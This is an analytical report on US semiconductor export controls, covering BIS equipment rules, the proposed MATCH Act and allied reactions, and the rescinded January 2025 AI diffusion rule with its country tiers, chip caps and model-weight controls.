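BIS removed the licence requirement for equipment exported from 33 countries. These included Japan, the Netherlands, most other European Union members, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. BIS took the idea of an exempt-country list from its 2022 Russia rules, but this list left out South Korea, which was on the Russia list. It also left out Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

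Officially, BIS could exempt a country if it had equivalent controls or if exempting it served American security and foreign policy. None of the four had matched the American controls on equipment, and they also offered ways around those controls. Lam has a large factory in Malaysia, Applied Materials builds machines in Singapore, and South Korea and Taiwan have their own toolmakers. If BIS had exempted these countries, American companies could have supplied Chinese factories from plants in Southeast Asia as long as the machines stayed below the de minimis threshold. The non-exempt list therefore restrained American companies' foreign plants as well as foreign competitors.

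Many of the exempt European countries make little chipmaking equipment, so exempting them had no downside for Washington. South Korea had more to gain from an exemption, but matching the American rules would have been awkward because Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory factories in China that need equipment and spare parts. BIS does not appear to have added any of the four to the list since.

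The exemption did not resolve American toolmakers' main complaint. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had to follow the American rules on listed products, advanced factories and named buyers, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still followed their own governments' lists.

### Did American companies lose business to allied ones?

The table gives the companies' approximate revenue from China in billions of dollars, taken from their accounts. Their financial years end in different months, and Tokyo Electron's figure for each year covers the twelve months ending the following March.

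| Supplier | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 7.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Lam Research | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| KLA | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Tokyo Electron | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| ASML | 3.1 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Total | 22.3 | 28.0 | 38.3 |

The five companies' combined revenue from China was therefore $22.3 billion in 2022, $28.0 billion in 2023 and $38.3 billion in 2024. Congressional investigators reached almost the same figure for 2024 in an October 2025 report. Chinese factories bought far more equipment after the controls began than before. Much of it was for making older kinds of chip that no government restricted, and some was stockpiled.

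The American share of these sales fell from 69% in 2022 to 54% in 2024, but this is weaker support for the toolmakers' complaint than it looks. ASML accounts for most of the change, and no American company makes a lithography machine that a Chinese factory could have bought instead. ASML was also delivering Chinese orders that it had been unable to fill earlier.

Tokyo Electron is the better comparison, because it sells many of the same kinds of machine as the American companies. With ASML excluded, the American share fell from 80% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. If the three American companies had kept their 2022 share, they would have sold about $1.2 billion (6%) more in 2024. This estimate may be too high. Tokyo Electron's year to March 2024 overlaps better with Lam's and KLA's 2024 financial years, and using it puts the American share at 79%.

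American companies probably lost some orders to Tokyo Electron, particularly from the most advanced factories, but total sales do not show a large shift. Chinese competitors may be a bigger threat. The revenue of NAURA, the largest Chinese toolmaker, doubled between 2022 and 2024 to about 30 billion yuan, or $4 billion. Even perfectly matched controls in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would not stop that growth, and they might speed it up.

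### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. Senators introduced a companion bill the same day. In June, Baumgartner filed a softer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

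| | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One extension, if allies are making progress | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for sales to the targeted factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at those factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

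Both versions combine a ban by product with a ban by buyer. The product ban would cover all of China. In the June text, it applies to "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning equipment that China does not make in quantity at comparable quality. The text names a minimum set, which includes the main American control entries for chipmaking machines and a further entry for less capable lithography equipment. Officials must also consider components such as DUV light sources, optics and lasers. The original bill named immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching machines. The latter cut deep holes at very low temperatures, and Lam is a leading maker of them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that sponsors later dropped the blanket ban on the etching machines.

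The buyer ban would cover advanced chip factories, factories belonging to certain Chinese chipmakers, and Chinese toolmakers. Almost any item for these buyers could need a licence, because the bill covers items with any controlled American content or with a chip that American technology probably helped to make. The June text exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix.

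"Servicing" is defined unusually broadly. It includes repairs, installation, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance. A Dutch engineer who talked a Chinese technician through a fault by telephone would need a licence.

### What happens if an ally does not align

American officials would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law. By the deadline, they would either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had equivalent controls in place or send Congress a list of those that did not. BIS would then have to apply American controls to equipment from the listed countries.

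The bill lets BIS do this directly, by claiming jurisdiction over the machines, or indirectly, by restricting what foreign companies may do with American components. The indirect route could be very effective against ASML, which makes the light sources for its DUV machines at a subsidiary in San Diego. BIS could forbid ASML from putting an American light source into a machine for China without claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine.

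The June text adds another route through General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to service or otherwise deal in an item while knowing that its export broke, or will break, American law. BIS could use it against maintenance of machines that had reached a Chinese factory illegally. The head of BIS would also have to write personally to the chief executives of the equipment companies concerned, setting out the rules and penalties, so that none of them could plausibly claim ignorance.

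An ally could get the American controls lifted later by adopting its own. But BIS would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. Under the June text, lenient licensing decisions count as weakening, so American officials would in effect audit Dutch and Japanese export licensing.

The 150-day deadline in the April text would be hard to meet. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took 177 days to bring its rule into force and the Netherlands took 217, even though both governments had already agreed to act and their rules were narrower than the ones the bill requires. Both would have met the 240-day deadline in the June text. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the 240-day deadline on 28 August.

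### The bill's route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years. But a committee vote does not get a bill to the floor, so the bill's supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Members often attach other measures to it because few want to vote it down.

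The House passed its defence bill in July, mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The first 176 floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* do not include the MATCH text, and the only entry under Baumgartner's name concerns munitions.

Its prospects looked better in the Senate. The Act would be in the manager's amendment, a package of additions that the bill's leaders assemble, according to a mid-July news report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished as *Tech* (2026). But Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. By early October the two chambers were reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

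On 5 December lawmakers were still trying to include the Act in the final defence bill and pass it before the holiday recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign coverage. The summary still gives the deadline as 150 days, so the negotiators may not have adopted the June text. A senior European official said the White House had told Europeans that the bill was Congress's own initiative. This avoids a quarrel with the allies but leaves them with nobody in the administration to bargain with over the text.

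### The case its supporters make

The sponsors argue that the present arrangement fails on security and is unfair to American companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that "This status quo puts American companies last." The sales figures only modestly support the claim of unfairness, but the security argument is stronger. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories. Nearly all of those sales were legal.

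FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, emphasizes maintenance most, arguing that without it the machines that make Huawei's chips could be obsolete within a few years. This is plausible because lithography machines need constant adjustment and replacement parts. But YMTC kept producing and expanding after American engineers left in 2022, and critics quoted by IO+ expect Chinese companies to take ASML's machines apart and copy them. A ban on servicing would probably lower output and raise costs well before it stopped production. The size of these effects would depend on how many spare parts the factories have stored.

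John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, has made a commercial argument for restricting ASML's sales to China. He told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then drive ASML out of the market. ASML cites the same risk to argue against restrictions.

American toolmakers have conflicting interests in the bill. Since 2022 they have argued that controls without allied participation hand sales to foreign competitors, which supports a bill like this one. But China is still one of their largest markets, and the bill would also tighten the rules on their machines and maintenance. The July news report describes significant opposition across the technology industry to this bill and two others on AI chips. The June text reflects the toolmakers' concern about competition. It bars the Commerce Department from granting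 an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, and adds that nothing in the section directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allied controls do not match in practice. That last clause fits poorly with the rest of the bill and could give a reluctant administration a reason to hold back.

### ASML and the Dutch government

ASML calls the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site 快科技 summarizes a Digitimes report. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year.

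Estimates of what ASML would lose vary widely because their assumptions differ. Servicing in China brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+ puts the maximum loss at $9 billion, which is close to ASML's total sales in China and so assumes that all its business there stops. JPMorgan's figure seems more consistent with the bill's text, since the June version spares foreign-owned factories and does not ban every kind of machine.

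The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and has since become more outspoken. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the United States should not decide export policy for Dutch companies. He is working with the European Commission, Germany and France. In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Members of parliament back the government, and some want European protective measures.

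Dutch critics also point out that the American government lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. They ask why an American company may sell China finished chips if Chinese AI is so dangerous that ASML must stop repairing old machines. The Act's sponsors can answer that many of them oppose those sales too. The administration, which would have to enforce the Act, can't give that answer because it permitted the sales.

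### The Commission, Japan and China

EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position, according to a Politico report relayed by Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss makes ASML's optics and Trumpf makes lasers for its EUV machines. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

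Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Leakage normally means that goods reach China in breach of the rules, and nobody has shown that this happens often with ASML's machines. The sponsors, however, object to what the rules allow. Better enforcement would not settle that disagreement, which is about how far China's chip industry should be held back.

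Export licensing is also a national power in the European Union, so the Commission can coordinate a response but cannot adopt the controls that the bill demands. Only the Dutch government can apply a stricter licensing policy to ASML's machines.

Japan's government does not appear to have taken a comparable public stand by early December 2026, although Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules. It has good reason to let the Dutch object in public, because Japan relies more heavily on American military protection than the Netherlands does and is more exposed to China. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan tightened its equipment controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

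China calls the bill long-arm jurisdiction and has encouraged European resistance to it. On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said he opposed unilateral measures with effects abroad. China has also adopted decrees that threaten penalties for companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so ASML could be punished in China or the United States for obeying the other country's law. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China retaliated by blocking exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages.

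### Whether threats have produced agreement

Japan and the Netherlands adopted matching laws within about seven months of the 2023 understanding, without a direct product rule for equipment. Both governments knew from the Huawei case that Washington could write one, so the threat may have helped. Because the agreement was voluntary, it was also narrower. The two countries chose their own lists and left out the American restrictions on factories and people.

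The dispute over ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines is the best evidence that unilateral American claims over foreign-made equipment can work. BIS claimed authority over the machines, and the Dutch government responded by controlling them itself. But by then the Dutch had little to lose by matching the American control, because ASML already needed an American licence for the sensitive sales and a Dutch rule returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government. The dispute also involved only two models, and officials handled it mostly in private.

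The December 2024 rules had mixed results. The Netherlands kept its exemption and added some measuring equipment to its export control list the following spring. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia had the same incentive to earn an exemption but apparently did not act on it. An exemption is worth less to a government whose companies would have to give up more sales to get it.

The MATCH Act goes much further than any of these earlier demands. It would cut off maintenance that brings ASML over $1 billion a year and require near-automatic refusals. Its public deadline also makes any concession look like giving in. So far it has hardened European opposition. Five other governments have joined the Dutch, and prime ministers are now involved in a dispute that export-control officials used to handle quietly.

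Some of this opposition is bargaining. The Dutch government gains by objecting loudly while the text can still change, and the longer deadline in the June version suggests that objections have had some effect. The government has described a milder response if the bill is enacted. It would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions, a much weaker step than ordering ASML to deliver, as France ordered Dresser's subsidiary to do in 1982. ASML could hardly obey such an order while its light sources come from San Diego.

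If the bill passes, ASML will probably comply whether or not the Dutch government agrees. But the American government could lose the help of Dutch officials, who now check ASML's customers, examine its shipments and decide which parts may go to which factory. BIS cannot easily do that work from Washington, and a Dutch government that regards the law as illegitimate would have little reason to do it for BIS.

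## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, sorted countries into three tiers, capped the number of chips most of them could receive, and put the most powerful AI models under export control. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The tiers never operated, so all claims about their effects are predictions.

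### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS's chip rules of October 2022 were aimed at China. They required a licence to export a chip if it had both a computing speed equal to at least 4,800 on today's TPP scale and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, met both thresholds. Within about a month NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but needed no licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a similar version of the H100, called the H800, which also needed no licence.

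In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange threshold and adding the performance-density test described earlier. It also extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for close partners. This added more than 40 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a D:5 country now needed a licence wherever the chips were going, so a Chinese cloud company could no longer avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

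Officials presumed denial of licence applications for China and the other embargoed countries, and approval in most other cases. Exports to much of the world still needed no licence. In December 2024 a Malaysian, Indian or Polish company could legally buy as many H100s as NVIDIA would sell it.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide requirement

The earlier controls were based on the judgement that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in Chinese military hands. BIS designed the new rule to address large numbers of chips in other countries. Developers train the most capable AI models on large clusters of chips, and BIS argued that if a cluster was in a poorly guarded place, smugglers could take the chips or thieves could steal a finished model. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without a licence requirement. BIS also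 had little information about who owned chips in those countries, because exports to them needed no licence.

In the rule's preamble, BIS accepted that foreign companies need large numbers of chips if the world is to benefit from AI, and that American developers may need to build some of their own clusters abroad. It therefore aimed to let foreign sales continue and smaller clusters spread more widely, while keeping the largest clusters in the United States and a few partner countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) calls the rule possibly the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history, because it covered where buyers could install chips and how they had to guard them, as well as who could buy.

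### Who was in each tier

| Tier | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer made certain promises |
| Middle | Every other country, among them Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil | Small orders free; larger ones under caps |
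| Bottom | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

JD Supra's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports of AI Chips* lists 23 countries in the bottom tier. MeriTalk puts the middle tier at about 120 countries, a widely reported number. The rule does not list the middle-tier countries, but subtracting the other two tiers from United Nations membership leaves about 150.

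BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security interests it shared with the United States. BIS did not publish how any country scored. The top tier did not fully match the list of exempt countries that BIS had drawn up six weeks earlier for chipmaking equipment. Poland and Switzerland were on that list but fell into the middle tier for chips, while South Korea and Taiwan were not on it but were in the top tier. The difference makes some sense, since a country can be a reliable place to install chips and still have toolmakers that sell to China. But it meant that a government could not tell from any one list how the United States regarded it.

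The top-tier exemption depended on the location of both the buyer and its headquarters. A Polish company's data centre in Berlin did not qualify, because Poland was in the middle tier. Top-tier buyers also had to certify that they would not resell the chips to companies from lower tiers without BIS's permission, or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Sellers had to send BIS the certificate once a buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

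### The limits in chips

BIS set its limits in TPP, so dividing a limit by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips it allows. For the H100, which has a TPP of about 15,830, the two basic limits for middle-tier countries are as follows.

- Country allocation, 2025 to 2027: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 chips
- Small-order exception, per buyer per year: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 1,700 chips

These match the roughly 50,000 in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* and the roughly 1,700 in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both numbers vary with the chip model. NVIDIA's B200, which was then just reaching customers, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same country allocation would have covered about 22,000 of them.

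Each country's allocation was a ceiling on all licensed chips installed there over three years. Officials would presume approval until licences reached the ceiling, then refuse further applications. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, and a country regained room when chips failed or left. Small orders did not count either, an exception BIS meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. This exception excluded sales through distributors, so the buyer had to order directly from an exporter, and all the subsidiaries of one parent company shared a single limit. A separate exception covered chips only passing through a private company's factory or warehouse, because otherwise every processor that went to Malaysia for packaging would have needed a licence.

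### Two kinds of authorised operator

A company that owned data centres could avoid the country allocation by becoming a "validated end user". BIS had created this status for data centres in October 2024, and the January 2025 rule split it into two types.

*Universal* status was open only to companies with headquarters in the top tier. A single approval let such a company build in any country outside the bottom tier, after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. The company could put at most 25% of its total computing power in middle-tier countries and at most 7% in any one of them, so using the full 25% required at least four countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

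Companies from the middle tier could also get *National* status, but it covered one country at a time. Each company had its own limit in each country, and that limit rose every quarter until 2027.

| Date | Limit per company per country (TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
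| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS chose these figures to keep a national operator about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Both kinds of operator had to run data centres that met FedRAMP High, the strictest American security standard for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. Server rooms could not have windows and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to count their chips for BIS twice a year, screen staff for past work with the Chinese government, and remove Chinese AI chips and some Chinese network equipment from their supply chains. National operators also had to give BIS a list of their customers and show that they could prove the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested doing this by timing the chips' replies to a nearby secure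 server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away.

These duties gave BIS a way to inspect foreign facilities, which it lacks under the direct product rule. As a condition of its status, an operator had to open its records to BIS and allow on-site reviews. American officials had relied on the same kind of consent in the 1982 pipeline dispute, when they pointed to companies' written promises, but this time each company would have made its promise directly to the American government.

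### One hundred thousand chips for Poland

Suppose buyers in Poland had wanted 100,000 H100s by the end of 2027. At 15,830 TPP each, the chips would have totaled 1.583 billion TPP, about twice the country's allocation.

| Route | Limit | H100s in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 for each buyer each year |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the country | 49,900 |
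| Ordinary licences, after Polish government assurances | 1.58 billion TPP for the country | 99,800 |
| One national operator | 5.06 billion TPP for the company by 2027 | 320,000 |
| One universal operator | 7% of the company's own computing power | 100,000, if it owned 1.43 million in all |

Small orders could have supplied the whole amount only if 20 unrelated buyers had each bought their maximum in all three years, and the chips would have been spread among them. Poland's allocation under ordinary licences would have covered just under half the amount. The allocation would have doubled if the Polish government had given Washington satisfactory assurances, but Poland would still have been about 190 chips short.

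A Polish company with national status could have installed almost exactly 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and more than three times as many by 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, this would not have used up the country's allocation, and several such companies could have operated side by side. An American cloud company could have built the cluster instead, but it could have placed only 7% of its chips in Poland, so it would have needed 1.43 million in total. Few if any companies owned that many at the start of 2025. Three companies with half a million chips each could have built the cluster together by placing 35,000 apiece in Poland.

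Polish companies could also have rented chips in Germany or Sweden. The rule did not limit running finished models on rented chips, and it restricted training on rented chips only for the most advanced models.

So Poland could have had its 100,000 chips and more, as long as BIS approved at least one large operator. For a country of that size, the caps did less to limit the number of chips than to make big projects depend on American approval and security standards. The caps were more restrictive for a government that wanted a very large cluster under its own control, as some in the Gulf did.

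### Control of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS put a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of *closed* models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It chose this measure because more computing generally produces a more capable model. Officials would presume denial for any recipient headquartered outside the top tier.

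A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% of its theoretical speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A middle-tier country's basic allocation was therefore enough to train a model at the threshold. When BIS said the allocation would allow only models "short of the frontier", it assumed that leading developers would soon be far beyond that threshold.

The rule also included a separate foreign direct product rule for model weights, through which BIS used its authority over a chip to claim authority over what a foreign customer made with it. Earlier versions covered goods made in a factory, but this one treated a data centre as the "plant", its AI chips as the "major component" and the weights as the product. If a French company had trained a large closed model in Sweden on NVIDIA chips, the weights would have been subject to the EAR, even if every engineer was French and all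 the data came from Europe. The company could have stored the weights in its own secure data centre in India, but it would have needed an American licence to give them to an Indian company, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

BIS deliberately left several large gaps. It did not control published weights because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer could add a moderate amount of training to a published model without making it subject to the controls. People anywhere could use a controlled model over the internet, as long as its weights stayed on the developer's servers.

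BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal them. The control would therefore cover fewer models whenever a developer, American or foreign, published a better one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its widely praised R1 model a week after BIS issued the rule.

### What a government could get by cooperating

Under the Russia rules of 2022, a government that adopted matching controls freed its companies from American licensing. The diffusion rule offered middle-tier governments more chips instead. PYMNTS's *White House Announces New Rules for Export of AI Technology* reports that they could double their caps by signing arrangements that aligned their approach to AI with Washington's. Under the rule itself, a government had to commit to protecting advanced chips in line with American security interests. The rule did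 not say that the government had to pass its own export control law, so an assurance could have fallen well short of what this report calls allied participation.

National status also depended on governments, although the text is inconsistent about how much. Under one passage, American officials "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving an operator, while another passage requires an arrangement between the two governments. On the stricter reading, a Polish company could not have become a national operator until Poland signed one, and it might have lost its status if either government later withdrew.

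This would have given companies a reason to press their governments to sign. BIS asked licence applicants who wanted more than the country allocation to name the foreign officials whom American negotiators should contact.

The reward had two weaknesses. Doubling the allocation did not help the many countries that would never have used 50,000 chips. The rule also gave governments no way to earn a place in the top tier, however good their controls. South Korea, by contrast, had joined the Russia exemption list within two weeks by promising to act. A government could read its place in the middle tier as a permanent judgement on its reliability. The rule's list of countries that had given assurances was empty when BIS published it, and BIS does not appear to have added any.

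### A border inside the European Union

The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier and 17 in the middle tier. Goods can normally be sold freely between members because the EU is a single market. Under the rule, a German company could have bought H100s without a licence but would have needed American permission to send them to Poland.

The tiers also divided the EU's own projects. In December 2024 EuroHPC, the body that buys supercomputers jointly with European governments, had chosen seven sites for "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to AI computing. Two of them, in Greece and Luxembourg, were in the middle tier. EuroHPC is headquartered in Luxembourg, so on a literal reading even a machine it owned in Finland would not have qualified for the top-tier exemption.

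Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day BIS issued the rule. In a joint statement, they said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. They had already raised this with the Biden administration and said they looked forward to discussing it with the next one.

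BIS could answer that each EU member handles its own export licensing and that some enforce it better than others. The trade in German and Italian machines through Kyrgyzstan suggests that free movement of goods makes controls harder to enforce. But Germany and Italy were in the top tier, so placement in that tier did not closely follow countries' records of diversion to Russia.

Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also protested. Poland was spending more than 4% of its national income on defence, the highest share in NATO, and hosted about 10,000 American troops. It had also been in the second of the four computer tiers in 1996, before it joined NATO. Swiss officials raised their country's position with Washington. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which opened in 2024, contains more than 10,000 NVIDIA processors of the H100's generation, and the Swiss allocation would have allowed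 almost five more machines of that size. The rule would probably have done little practical harm to either country in the first three years. Their officials objected mostly to the ranking itself, and to the risk that investors would prefer to build data centres in countries without a cap.

Larger middle-tier countries had a stronger complaint about their allocations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that every middle-tier country received the same allocation, which meant one H100 for about every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, criticises the unclear method behind the allocations and says that countries like India would have to align with American export policy to get more computing power.

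A uniform cap was easy to administer and spared BIS from ranking 150 countries. But most of the total would have gone unused, because small countries would have used almost none of their allocations and could not pass the remainder to India or Malaysia.

### What the chip and cloud companies said

NVIDIA attacked the rule within hours. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, wrote that the administration had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret, and that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. He also claimed, largely wrongly, that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. BIS had widened an existing licence exception so that exporters could send chips not designed or marketed for data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. His complaint about secrecy was fairer. The Semiconductor Industry Association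 also objected that BIS had rushed out such a large change days before a new president took office, without meaningful advice from industry. BIS invited comments only after the rule had formally taken effect, though before companies had to comply.

Oracle's executive vice-president Ken Glueck had criticised the plan a week earlier, predicting that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to China. That figure is hard to accept, because customers in the United States accounted for almost half of NVIDIA's revenue in the year to January 2025, and the rule did not limit what they could buy for use at home.

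Oracle had a better argument that the rule put it at a disadvantage. It was planning large data centres in Malaysia, and the 7% limit was a share of each company's total chips. A cloud company with 200,000 H100s could have put only 14,000 in Malaysia, while one with a million could have put 70,000 there. The rule therefore favoured the biggest American cloud companies over smaller American ones and over companies from the middle tier.

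Microsoft stood to gain more than most from universal status, and its president, Brad Smith, said at first that it could comply fully. By late February he was asking the new administration to keep the rule's security standards for data centres but remove its caps on middle-tier countries. He argued that customers in Poland, Switzerland or India would not commit to American technology if they doubted they could get enough of it later, and that China would gain as it had with 5G networks.

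This is the most serious objection to the rule, because it holds even if the caps were not tight in 2025. A government planning its data centres for a decade could reasonably worry about the limits for 2028, which Washington had not yet set. But China had few chips to offer instead, since Chinese companies wanted far more than Huawei could make. A middle-tier country that turned away from NVIDIA in 2025 would have struggled to fill even one large data centre with Chinese chips.

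### The case for the rule

Lennart Heim, then at RAND, defended the framework in January 2025. He argued that the United States had a large lead in AI chips that might not last, and that the framework would let it use that lead to set security standards abroad while foreign buyers had no alternative suppliers. Heim accepted that limits could push countries towards Chinese suppliers in the longer run. He also expected American cloud companies to keep expanding abroad, since universal operators could build throughout the middle tier.

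The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in April and asked BIS to tighten part of it. The company wanted a lower limit for small orders, because a smuggler could set up several companies and buy up to 1,700 H100s through each without a licence. The exception relied on the buyer's own statement that it had not exceeded its limit, which a front company could falsify. Anthropic also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

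Supporters and critics often worried about different dangers. Heim and Anthropic thought the worst outcome was chips or models leaking to China. Smith and Glueck were more worried that foreign customers would build their AI industries on Chinese products. A rule strict enough to prevent leaks could make customers more likely to turn to those products, and nobody had good evidence on how large either effect would be. BIS itself said it was imposing the licence requirement partly to find out where the chips were.

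### The decision of May 2025

In February Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said the framework appeared to have support from both parties and that Biden's officials said they had consulted the incoming administration. But on 7 May a Commerce Department spokesperson called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic and promised a simpler one. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced it was rescinding the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS also promised to formalise the decision and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, but the formal repeal did not follow promptly.

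BIS's reasons were that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with paperwork, and that they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler said the administration would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. NVIDIA, Microsoft and the European Commission had made largely the same arguments. In the announcement, BIS did not dispute its earlier finding that Chinese companies were obtaining chips through third countries.

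The paperwork argument is hard to assess, because BIS had estimated in January that the rule would add only 800 submissions a year. That estimate, which looks low for a worldwide licence requirement, covered only filings with the government and left out the cost of rebuilding data centres to American standards. The diplomatic argument has better support, since several governments had protested before the rule blocked any chip shipments to them.

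The rule lasted four months and produced almost no evidence about the tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began counting licensed chips against the country allocations on 13 January and last updated its public tally on 10 February. Exporters could use the new exceptions at once, and *New BIS License Type C75* gave them a filing code for small orders. But nobody had to obey the caps, and foreign governments had little reason to bargain over a rule that the new president might withdraw. BIS had received 67 public comments by the close of the comment period (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

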